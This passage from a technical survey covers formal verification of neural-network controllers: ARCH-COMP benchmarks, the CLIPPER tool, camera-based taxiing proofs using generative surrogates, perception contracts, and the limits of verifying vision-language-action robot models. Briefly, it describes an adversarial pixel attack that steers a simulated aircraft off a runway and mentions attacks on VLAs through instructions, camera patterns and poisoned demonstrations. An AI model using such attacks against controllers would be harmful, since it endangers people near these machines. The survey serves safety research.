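The researchers conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model, but their figures support a weaker claim. With the surfaces covered, the two networks that Verisig could not verify were safe in 19 of 20 runs and the verified ones in 90 of 100, so the verified networks were no safer in these runs. In the unchanged hallway, the seven networks verified with 5 mm slices did better than the others. The difference may come from the training, because six of those seven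 were trained with TD3 and every network in the other two groups with DDPG.

The ground robot's remedy for sensor errors, a larger safe distance, would not work here, because a reflected ray can be wrong by more than 4 m and no hallway is wide enough for such a margin. The model could instead allow rays to go missing, but four of these networks crash in simulations of that model, so they could not be proved safe in it. The researchers tried to train a network that copes with missing rays, but the learning algorithms they used could not produce one. They suggest networks with some memory of earlier scans, which might help because a wall cannot suddenly vanish between scans. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) studies a runtime monitor instead, and tests it on a simulated version of this car with three or five rays missing.

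### The 2026 benchmarks

The standard test for closed-loop verifiers is a category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows ten of those benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Result in 2026 |
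|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 25 neurons | Proved |
| Aircraft receiving vertical advice | 3 | 5 of 20, in each of nine networks | Safe from the slowest initial descent, unsafe from the two fastest |
| Cart with a rotating arm (TORA) | 4 | 3 of 100, or 3 of 20 | Proved for all three networks |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | Proved |
| Robot passing an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | Proved for both networks |
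| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | No answer |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | Proved |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | Proved by two of three tools |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | Disproved |

The other two are a double pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, each with four variables. For the double pendulum, the tools proved one network safe and another unsafe. Only CORA verified the pole, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width.

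Sasaki and colleagues call the networks fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, so even the racing car's 21 rays would exceed the maximum. The networks receive quantities such as positions and speeds directly, so they avoid the part of the racing-car problem that took most of the time. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, apart from large speed-ups in one tool. Training can matter as much as size. In the obstacle benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds for an ordinarily trained network and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size that had been trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

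The docking benchmark can leave an over-approximation little room for error. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target. At the nearest and fastest starting point, its speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-approximation that adds 2 per cent to the speed produces a false alarm. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit. The tool JuliaReach verified the benchmark after halving the range of starting speeds.

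### Branch and bound through the network and the plant

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the branch-and-bound method used for networks in isolation to the whole closed loop. Its program, CLIPPER, encloses the nonlinear terms in the plant's equations between linear bounds, as network verifiers do with neurons, so it can carry bounds through the network and the plant over many time steps in a single calculation.

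Air drag, for example, depends on the square of the speed. For x between 0 and 1, x² lies between the lines x − 1/4 and x, which are 1/4 apart. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1/2, each half has its own pair of lines, and the gap shrinks to 1/16. Besides neurons, the program can split the starting states or the states at a later moment.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from nine of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The table gives the time in seconds for CLIPPER and four competing tools. A dash means the tool found no answer or could not represent the problem.

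| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification holds** | | | | | |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA, first network | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Car driving to a target | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Rotating rigid body | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Obstacle, ordinary network | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
| Obstacle, robust network | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – |
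| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Specification fails; time to compute the reachable set** | | | | | |
| TORA, second network | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA, third network | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Single pendulum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Airplane | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – |

CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve problems and proved six of the eight specifications that hold. It solved every problem that any competitor solved. CORA was faster when the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER describes each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and such a box drawn around a square turned by 45 degrees is 1.41 times as wide as the square. This excess accumulates over many steps, so CLIPPER has to split more often to compensate.

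The plant was again the main difficulty. On these benchmarks, CLIPPER always split the state and never a neuron. For the car driving to a target, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could be either active or inactive in the first pass.

All these tests use discrete time, in which the state jumps from one time step to the next and the motion in between is ignored. This can change the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved the single pendulum's specification for continuous motion with a network that acts every 0.05 seconds. The specification fails in the discrete version, and immrax found that it also fails if the network acts continuously. For the quadrotor, two tools verified the continuous-time version, one in 33 seconds and the other in 58 minutes, but no tool verified the discrete version.

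One of CLIPPER's six proofs does not fit the printed model. In the first TORA problem, the cart must stay within 2 units of the centre, and the article gives a time step of one second. The cart starts at about 0.65 with a velocity of about −0.65. Each step adds the velocity to the position and subtracts the old position from the velocity, so the position goes to 0, then −1.3, then −2.6. The rotating arm can change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step, which is too little to keep the cart within the limit. Four other tools also reported a proof, so the calculations most likely used a shorter step than the article states.

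Akinwande and colleagues write that the best existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous machines. They say CLIPPER's main limitation is its use of boxes, and they plan to try more flexible shapes and better rules for choosing splits. They also tried CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system with camera input, where earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided.

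## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by camera

The racing car's model calculates each laser reading from the car's position and heading. A camera image also depends on the light, the weather, the paint on the ground and whatever else is in view, so nobody has a formula for it or an exact description of all the images possible from a given spot. A verifier needs such a description because a proof about a network covers every input in a stated set.

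A proof that had to cover every combination of pixels would fail. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible grey pictures with only 8 × 16 pixels and 256 shades, and nearly all of them are noise. The controller would steer the wrong way on some of these, even though no camera will ever take them.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues train a second neural network to generate plausible camera images. They then prove that an aircraft stays on the runway for every image this network can generate.

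### A controller that sees 128 pixels

The controller comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B taxies along a runway at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture a second. Each colour picture has 200 × 360 pixels with three values each, or 216,000 numbers. Julian and colleagues shrink it in four steps:

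1. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They convert the rest to a grey image of 128 × 256 pixels.
3. They divide this into 128 squares and keep the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each, which preserves the painted lines.
4. They shift all the values so that the average brightness is 0.5, which makes the controller less sensitive to the lighting.

The result is an 8 × 16 greyscale image. A network with only 32 ReLU neurons can use this image to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway.

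In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft always stayed within about a metre of the centre line after the first 20 seconds. Julian and colleagues then searched for small disturbances that would make it fail, using a network verifier to find the change to each picture that affects the steering most. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.028 was enough to steer the aircraft off the runway within 26 pictures. Random disturbances of up to 0.035 never moved it more than 5 m from the centre line, even when the researchers picked the worst of 5,000 for each picture. The successful attacks took the aircraft across the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes.

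This search covers only small changes to pixels, but a skid mark or a change in the light can alter many pixels by a large amount.

### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the simulator's. The training set held 10,000 simulator pictures from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and its heading up to 30 degrees off.

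The generator takes four numbers as input: the position p, the heading error θ, and two latent variables that have no fixed meaning. During training, the latent variables take random values between −1 and 1, and the generator learns to use them for differences between pictures with the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

The generator's output and the controller's input are both 8 × 16 images, so the researchers could join the two into a single network. This network takes in the position, the heading and the two latent variables, and outputs the controller's estimates of p and θ. The image is now an internal layer, so the verifier has to cover ranges of only four inputs.

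The first generator had convolutional layers, which most network verifiers of the time could not handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate its images. They also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to draw almost nothing except the gaps between the dashes.

### The proof and its limits

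With angles in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. An aircraft 5 m from the centre line and parallel to it steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. In a time step Δt, its position and heading change as follows:

- p increases by vΔt sin θ.
- θ increases by (v/L)Δt tan φ.

The speed v is 5 m/s, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m.

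Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, each covering about 17 cm of sideways position and half a degree of heading. For every cell, a verifier used branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft might enter next. To find the safe cells, a program worked backwards from the runway's edges, 10 m from the centre line, and ruled out every cell from which the aircraft might cross an edge.

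The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for cells near an edge in which the aircraft points outwards. From many of these, the aircraft would leave the runway even if the network made no errors. For example, an aircraft 9.5 m from the centre line and pointing 20 degrees outwards steers back at about 16 degrees, but drifts roughly another metre before it is parallel to the edge.

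In the second result, the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the computed set of possible states shrinks to a small region around the centre line and then stops changing. This region is an invariant, so the aircraft stays there for as long as it taxies. This result doesn't imply the first, because an aircraft that starts 9.9 m from the centre line and points 10 degrees outwards briefly crosses the edge before returning.

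The first verification attempts also showed that the generator produced images with artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1. Katz and colleagues therefore limited both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which is 64 per cent of the original square. This was reasonable, since no camera would take those pictures, but they changed the set of images after seeing what made the proof difficult.

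The theorem therefore applies to a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the camera. It covers every sequence of pictures that the imitation generator can produce with latent variables in the smaller range. These variables may change arbitrarily from one picture to the next, so the proof includes sequences in which the dashes flicker in and out of view. It does not cover real pictures that the generator cannot produce.

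### How well the drawn images cover the real ones

To measure this gap, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Their distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. The imitation generator had much higher recall than the one trained directly against the discriminator.

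Recall estimates, from a sample, how likely another picture from the same source is to be close to one the generator produces. Here the source is 200 metres of one simulated runway. The generator was also trained on the pictures used to measure recall, which favours it. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work.

A real picture could also be close to a drawn one and still make the controller steer differently. In one of the successful attacks by Julian and colleagues, none of the 128 pixels changed by more than 0.028, so the picture moved by a distance of at most 0.32. A proof that also allowed some noise around every drawn picture would be stronger, and Katz and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

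### Tighter bounds for the same surrogate

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two reasons why the computed sets were larger than necessary. First, the original method calculates the range of steering angles for a cell and combines it with the range of headings as if the two were independent. But the controller steers back harder when the aircraft points further outwards, so the extremes rarely occur together. Second, the method rounds its result up to whole cells after every step.

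They addressed the first problem by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together. For the second, they combined two steps into one calculation and rounded only at the end.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | – |
| Motion included | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Motion included, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

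The original method's final region is 175 per cent larger than the best one. The best region took 77 times as long to compute as the one in the middle row. The extra accuracy matters on harder problems. When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Cai and colleagues also introduced the emergency-braking system that CLIPPER was later tested on. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must brake in time, using images of 32 × 32 pixels. The state consists of the distance (up to 60 m) and the speed (up to 30 m/s), and is divided into 100 × 100 cells.

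Analysing one step at a time did not prove any cell safe, not even for a car that was almost stationary 60 m from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 m long and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so a car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 cm per step. The calculation rounds up to whole cells, so it allows for up to 0.6 m of movement per step, enough to reach the obstacle after 100 steps, or five seconds. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, and the rest remained undecided.

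A controller that acts less often is slightly less safe, but it is much easier to verify because the rounding happens less often. When Cai and colleagues reduced the rate from 20 to 10 decisions per second, the number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7 per cent, while the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent.

### Colour images and latent variables with a meaning

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, who developed CLIPPER, have since settled the whole grey benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They first search each cell for a crash by simulation and then try several kinds of proof. The most productive kind calculates which states the car can reach partway through the run, works backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it, and shows that the two sets do not overlap. This proved 3,774 of the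 6,536 safe cells.

They also replaced the GAN with a different surrogate they call a stochastic world model. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting, and each training picture comes with their values. A proof can then cover a stated range of lighting conditions, whereas a range of a GAN's latent variables doesn't correspond to any particular conditions. The new surrogates are also smaller and more accurate. On the taxiing problem, one with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen simulator pictures better than the imitation generator of Katz and colleagues, which has 232,000 parameters.

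| Braking system, 20 decisions per second | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The grey benchmark took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The colour version has taken 550 so far, and the program has not yet analysed 1,822 of its undecided cells.

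The completed result covers the grey GAN, which imitates the camera poorly. Its images score 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical, while the colour world model's score 0.823. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects even the better surrogate to the camera it replaces, which is itself simulated.

They also simplified the colour controller. The original estimates distance with attention layers, in which any part of the image can influence any other, and verifiers can bound such layers only loosely. In about ten hours the program verified 120 cells with a convolutional network but only 10 with the attention network at its original size. The original network, though harder to verify, estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the convolutional one.

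Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use larger images (96 × 96 grey pixels) and remove the latent variables, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to make the controller act as it would on the real image, and to be most accurate in the parts that affect the controller. On four simulated tasks, the computed range of the safety margin was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. For a pole balanced on a cart, a better rule for splitting the starting states reduced the undecided share from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent. These proofs cover 20 control steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the pole.

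Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables without a physical meaning force the verifier to consider pictures the camera would never take. Akinwande and colleagues object that a surrogate with a single picture per state leaves out changes in the environment, which are the main reason cameras are hard to verify. This objection is decisive for a car on a public road, because the light can change within an hour and a proof for one kind of light gives little assurance about another. In a factory with constant lighting, the simpler surrogate may be enough.

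Even a 96 × 96 pixel image contains only about 4 per cent as many numbers as the taxiing aircraft's original picture. The method in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also requires fairly low-resolution greyscale images.

### Bounding the perception error instead

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. It treats the camera and network together as a sensor that measures position with some error, and proves that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within limits. The ground robot's proof used a fixed limit. For a camera, the limit usually has to vary with position and lighting, because a runway's appearance changes, unlike that of the game objects that template matching could find.

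Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, derived the limits from the safety requirement. Their simulated car keeps its lane using colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. They calculated the largest set of position estimates that keeps the car safe in each situation, and a program checker confirmed the result. Then they measured how often the real network's estimates fell within the set. The rate was over 90 per cent under some conditions and much lower under others.

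Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, develop this idea into a method for landing an aircraft. A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of permitted estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the real perception system always returns an estimate from the set.
- Correctness: the aircraft is safe whichever estimates from the set the controller receives.

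Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real aircraft is safe, provided the model of its motion is right. A reachability program can prove correctness, but conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, so Li and colleagues estimate it from data.

In the simulation, the aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and uses a neural network to find the runway. The program learned a contract from 40,000 samples, then removed lighting conditions until it could prove that the aircraft met its requirement under the rest. For example, it excluded a range of sun angles at nearly normal brightness, where glare hides the runway markings. This was useful to find, because the aircraft violated the requirement in eight of ten simulated landings under excluded conditions.

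Under the remaining conditions, 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates conformed to the contract. All 30 test landings were safe, although one left the computed reachable set. The landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410, or roughly 14 per landing, were outside the contract. The theorem requires every estimate to meet the contract, so it did not strictly apply to a typical landing, and the evidence that these landings were safe comes from the simulations. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) has the same gap, since it also validates conformance with data.

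In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate the probability of failure instead of analysing the worst case. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways using colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. From 11,108 labelled pictures, they counted how often the network mistakes one position or heading for another. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network recognised this in 67.5 per cent of the pictures. They replace the camera and the network with a table of these error rates, and a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This takes less than a tenth of a second, and a larger network or image would not make it slower.

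The result depends on the pictures being representative. The model also treats errors as independent, but a shadow that causes an error in one picture is likely to be there in the next. Long runs of the same error, which are the most dangerous, may therefore be more common than in the model.

Lighting strongly affects the error rates. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They use a separate table for each condition and derive a limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches. Each further condition, such as fog, needs its own set of labelled pictures.

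## What the proofs assumed, and how multimodal models break the assumptions

The table describes one proof from each of the seven cases.

| Case | State | What the controller receives | Network | Guarantee | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot among moving obstacles | 10 variables, 4 of them for one obstacle | Its own position and speed, and the obstacle's position | None | While moving, it never touches anything, for an unlimited time. | Errors, braking power and obstacle speeds stay within fixed limits. |
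| Two aircraft | 3 variables | The same 3 | None | From outside the unsafe set, the evader can always avoid a collision. | Both aircraft obey the equations and their turning limits. |
| Robot looking for Nemo | 16 discrete states | Its region and one yes-or-no reading | None | It does its task in every run. | The map and the sensor are correct. |
| Learning agent with a shield (hot-water tank) | 602 discrete states | Water level and valve setting | Any size | It never breaks the rule, even while learning. | The tank behaves as the abstraction allows. |
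| Collision avoidance for drones | 7 variables | 5 numbers for each network | 45 networks of 300 neurons | Each single advisory meets a condition throughout a region. | The inputs are exact. |
| Model racing car | 4 variables | 21 laser readings | 2 layers of 64 or 128 neurons | It keeps 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds. | Every laser ray returns. |
| Taxiing aircraft | 2 variables | 128 pixels | 32 neurons, plus about 1,000 in the image generator | It stays on the runway for an unlimited time, from most starting states. | The generator can draw whatever the camera sees. |

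No machine in the table has more than ten continuous state variables. A shield can restrict a network of any size because the shield's proof does not cover the network. In the proofs that do cover a network, the network takes at most 128 numbers as input.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: an encoder that turns the images into lists of numbers called tokens, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into commands for the robot. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a VLA around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an existing model with 552 billion parameters. They left that model unchanged and trained only the parts that produce the movements.

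### Knowing where everything is

The first of the three assumptions Fulton and colleagues question is that the controller receives every safety-relevant quantity as a number, at least to within a known error. Their example is a car that has to stop at a stop sign at position m and uses the ground robot's rule to decide when it may accelerate. No sensor on a real car measures m, so software first has to find the sign in a camera image.

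A VLA can drive the robot without calculating m. In ScaleVLA, the language model passes on 5,120 numbers for each token, none of which is labelled as, for example, "position of the plug". The model's success rate also depends on the scene. It succeeded in 96.8 and 98.6 per cent of attempts on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks, but the average fell to 45.1 per cent when the experimenters changed the surroundings or the objects. Smaller models managed at most 31.3 per cent. A failed task is not necessarily an accident, and the test does not separate errors in seeing from errors in acting. Still, an error limit measured in familiar scenes would be a poor guide to errors in unfamiliar ones.

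One remedy is a separate detector for the few objects that matter for safety, like the one that found the car and the coyote in Road Runner. But it is hard to show that the detector works. Fulton and colleagues say it is hard to define in general what makes a vision system correct, and propose verifying conditions that any correct one must meet over time, such as that an object should not vanish between two images. In 2019, tools for hybrid systems could handle time but usually only 10 to 15 differential equations, while tools for image networks could handle large inputs but not time. CLIPPER and the work that followed it now combine the two kinds of analysis for small images.

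*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay in defence of proofs about physical machines, suggests treating perception like other hardware. Engineers would measure how often each sensor fails, add spare sensors and calculate a limit on the probability of failure. If two cameras each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 images and fail independently, both will miss one once in a million. But in fog the cameras tend to fail together, and the true rate may be close to one in 1,000.

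### Predicting what others will do

The proofs also assume that the model includes every action the other agents might take, though it can leave open which one they choose. The ground robot's proof does this by assuming only a maximum speed for obstacles, and the aircraft game does it by considering the worst case within the pursuer's turning limit.

With a VLA, the choices of the person giving the instructions also matter. The robot looking for Nemo reacted to a single yes-or-no reading, whereas a VLA with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be given about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word strings. Some of the people involved may also want the robot to misbehave. The survey by Li and colleagues covers attacks through the wording of instructions, patterns placed in the camera's view and the demonstrations from which a VLA learns.

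Worst-case reasoning can deal with hostile instructions if the proof concerns the robot's motion. The ground robot is safe whichever permitted arc its software picks, even if a hostile instruction influenced the choice. Limits on how other people move are harder to justify. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows them does not cause accidents as long as its sensors are right, although another car may hit it. The essay excludes pedestrians who jump out in front of the car away from a crosswalk, other illegal acts, and lightning.

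These exclusions are reasonable on a road, where traffic law already determines who must give way. No such rules apply in a kitchen, so a proof for a household robot would have to allow for a toddler grabbing its arm. The arm would probably have to be very slow or very weak.

### Equations that match the motion

Fulton and colleagues' last assumption is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict what each action does. In the stop-sign example, the condition for accelerating comes from solving these equations, so if they are wrong, the condition is wrong too.

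The ground robot's equations describe only the robot, because it is not supposed to touch anything. A robot that handles objects also needs equations for the objects. On a real two-armed robot, the model of Yu and colleagues plugged in a charger in nine of ten trials, while a version built on a two-billion-parameter model succeeded in four. Most of the improvement was in aligning and inserting the plug, where contact matters, rather than in reaching for or grasping it. The network learned the task from demonstrations, without equations for friction or the bending of the cable. A proof that the robot never damages the socket would need such equations.

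Large models also take longer to respond. In the charger task, the median delay for each batch of commands was 0.384 seconds. In the ground-robot example, raising the longest time between decisions from 0.05 to 0.384 seconds increases the required distance from 0.60 m to 1.42 m. Even 1.42 m would not be enough for a proof, because the formula requires the longest possible delay, and half of the delays are longer than the median.

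A rough model is sometimes good enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends mathematical guarantees for AI, mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The researchers used three extra springs to model the hardest part to simulate, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber, and the robot beat most human players. The essay concedes that this simplification has no certified error limit, and suggests a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the real data depart from the model. The example is stronger evidence about performance than about safety, because the robot only loses a point when the model predicts a bounce badly, while a safety proof depends on the model's worst prediction.

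A machine could also correct its own equations. Fulton and colleagues gave a version of their game-playing agent a list of its actions and let it learn what each one does. The agent arrived at much better safety constraints than those based on the designers' assumptions, though the researchers call these experiments exploratory.

Physical tests remain necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements covering, for example, the choice of grasping point and the force applied. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not fit the hardware's limitations.

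### Writing the requirement as a formula

All seven proofs also assume that somebody can write the requirement as a formula over the state, such as "the distance to every obstacle is above zero". "Tidy the kitchen without damaging anything" is much harder to write this way. A robot arm has almost the same positions and speeds when it pours water into a glass as when it pours it into a toaster, and only the object differs. A formula can include the proposition "toaster", but then somebody has to list everything that water must not touch, and a network has to recognise each item.

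Language models can help write the formulas, but the instructions in Schön and colleagues' tests mostly concerned places, objects and the order of actions, and none required a definition of damage.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety specification does not have to express everything people want. It can rule out certain parts of the state space, chosen cautiously for one setting, while a separate specification describes the task. An AI system could look for gaps in a draft specification by working out its surprising consequences. People can also read and criticise an explicit rule, which is harder to do with values a model has absorbed in training.

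For a robot, one such rule might be that its hand never moves faster than 0.25 m/s within a metre of a person. This would prevent many injuries without requiring a definition of harm. The essay also concedes that natural language is too open a domain for specifying a chatbot's safety. A VLA receives instructions in natural language but acts by moving, so rules about speed, force and forbidden areas can cover every task it performs. A rule about the toaster still depends on what the task means.

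### A controller small enough to analyse

The proofs also assume that a verifier can analyse the controller or that a simpler abstraction can replace it. The next table compares networks from the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, with the compact VLA in *SmoLSTM* (2026) and with ScaleVLA.

| Network | Parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
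| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 numbers |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million numbers |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 numbers |
| *SmoLSTM* | 320 million | Camera images and an instruction |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion | Camera images and an instruction |

The competition's figures are the sizes of networks that verifiers attempted, and not every attempt ends in a proof. ScaleVLA has 4,000 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest of these networks. To produce each movement, however, it uses only some of its parameters for each token and stops after 20 of its 40 layers.

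The size of the input is less of an obstacle. Two colour images of 448 × 448 pixels contain 1.2 million numbers, as many as the input of the Collins Aerospace network. But verifying an image network typically means checking whether small changes to one particular image can alter the result. A robot that makes one decision every 384 milliseconds makes 75,000 in an eight-hour day, and nobody knows in advance which images it will see.

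The language model in a VLA is usually a transformer, whose attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU neurons because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at two opposite corners of this square and −1 at the other two. At the centre, where the product is 0, any plane that stays below the product is therefore at most −1 and any plane that stays above it is at least 1, which leaves a gap of at least 2. For a ReLU neuron with an input between −1 and 1, two parallel lines half a unit apart vertically are enough to bound the output.

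Splitting also helps less with the product, because splitting the range of x at zero only halves the gap, whereas splitting a ReLU neuron into its active and inactive cases makes the bounds exact. An attention layer with 200 tokens compares 40,000 pairs of tokens, and each comparison is a sum of many such products.

So far, verifiers have proved properties only of small transformers. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN accept transformers, and the competition posed 200 questions about two that classify small images, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per question. For the closed-loop emergency-braking system, Akinwande and colleagues verified far fewer cells when the system used attention layers than when it did not. Li and colleagues list certified robustness for a robot's whole trajectory among the main open problems for VLAs.

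ScaleVLA's decoder is also hard to verify. It refines random numbers into commands in four passes through a 32-layer network, so inaccuracies in the bounds can build up over 128 layers. The random numbers follow a bell curve and have no upper limit, so a proof for every possible start would have to cover an infinite range unless the designer makes the program redraw extreme values.

Verifying only the last part of a compact VLA would involve a smaller network, but that network's possible inputs would be hard to specify. At each step, *SmoLSTM* condenses its images and instruction into 217 tokens of 512 numbers each, about 111,000 numbers in total. The part that turns these into movements has at most 40 million parameters. Both figures are below those of VGGNet16. However, verification would require knowing which combinations of these numbers can occur when the robot is, say, 30 cm from a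 person. The taxiing aircraft's camera raised the same problem, though people can at least look at a picture and judge whether it is realistic, which they cannot do with these numbers.

A designer can avoid analysing the network by putting a proved filter behind it, as with the shields. Another option is to sample the network's outputs, as the verifier NNV does in a mode based on conformal prediction. This mode scales better to large networks and inputs, but its guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

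### What faster computers would not change

Computing power limits the size of network that can be verified, though better algorithms and hardware raise that limit every year. Verification is also limited by how much we know about what a camera will see, what people will do, how a cable bends and what counts as damage, and faster computation doesn't supply that knowledge. In the grey-image version of the braking problem, the computation is complete, but the result covers only the generator's pictures. A computer 1,000 times faster would finish the racing car's slowest proof in 15 minutes, but the car would still crash when a shiny surface deflected its laser rays.

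Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the barriers to specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules are fundamental, not merely practical. It reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, are NP-complete. This does not rule out useful checks, since Reluplex settled most of the questions it was given about the drone networks even though checking them is also NP-complete in general.

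Limits that come from a lack of knowledge can also shrink, but only if someone measures things like how often sensor rays go missing in a real hallway or how much weaker a worn brake is than a new one.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using proofs of this kind for advanced AI in general. One of the co-authors summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes what each output would cause, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks every output against both before the output takes effect. The thermostat proof has the same three parts, and this design applies them to power grids, supply chains and laboratories.

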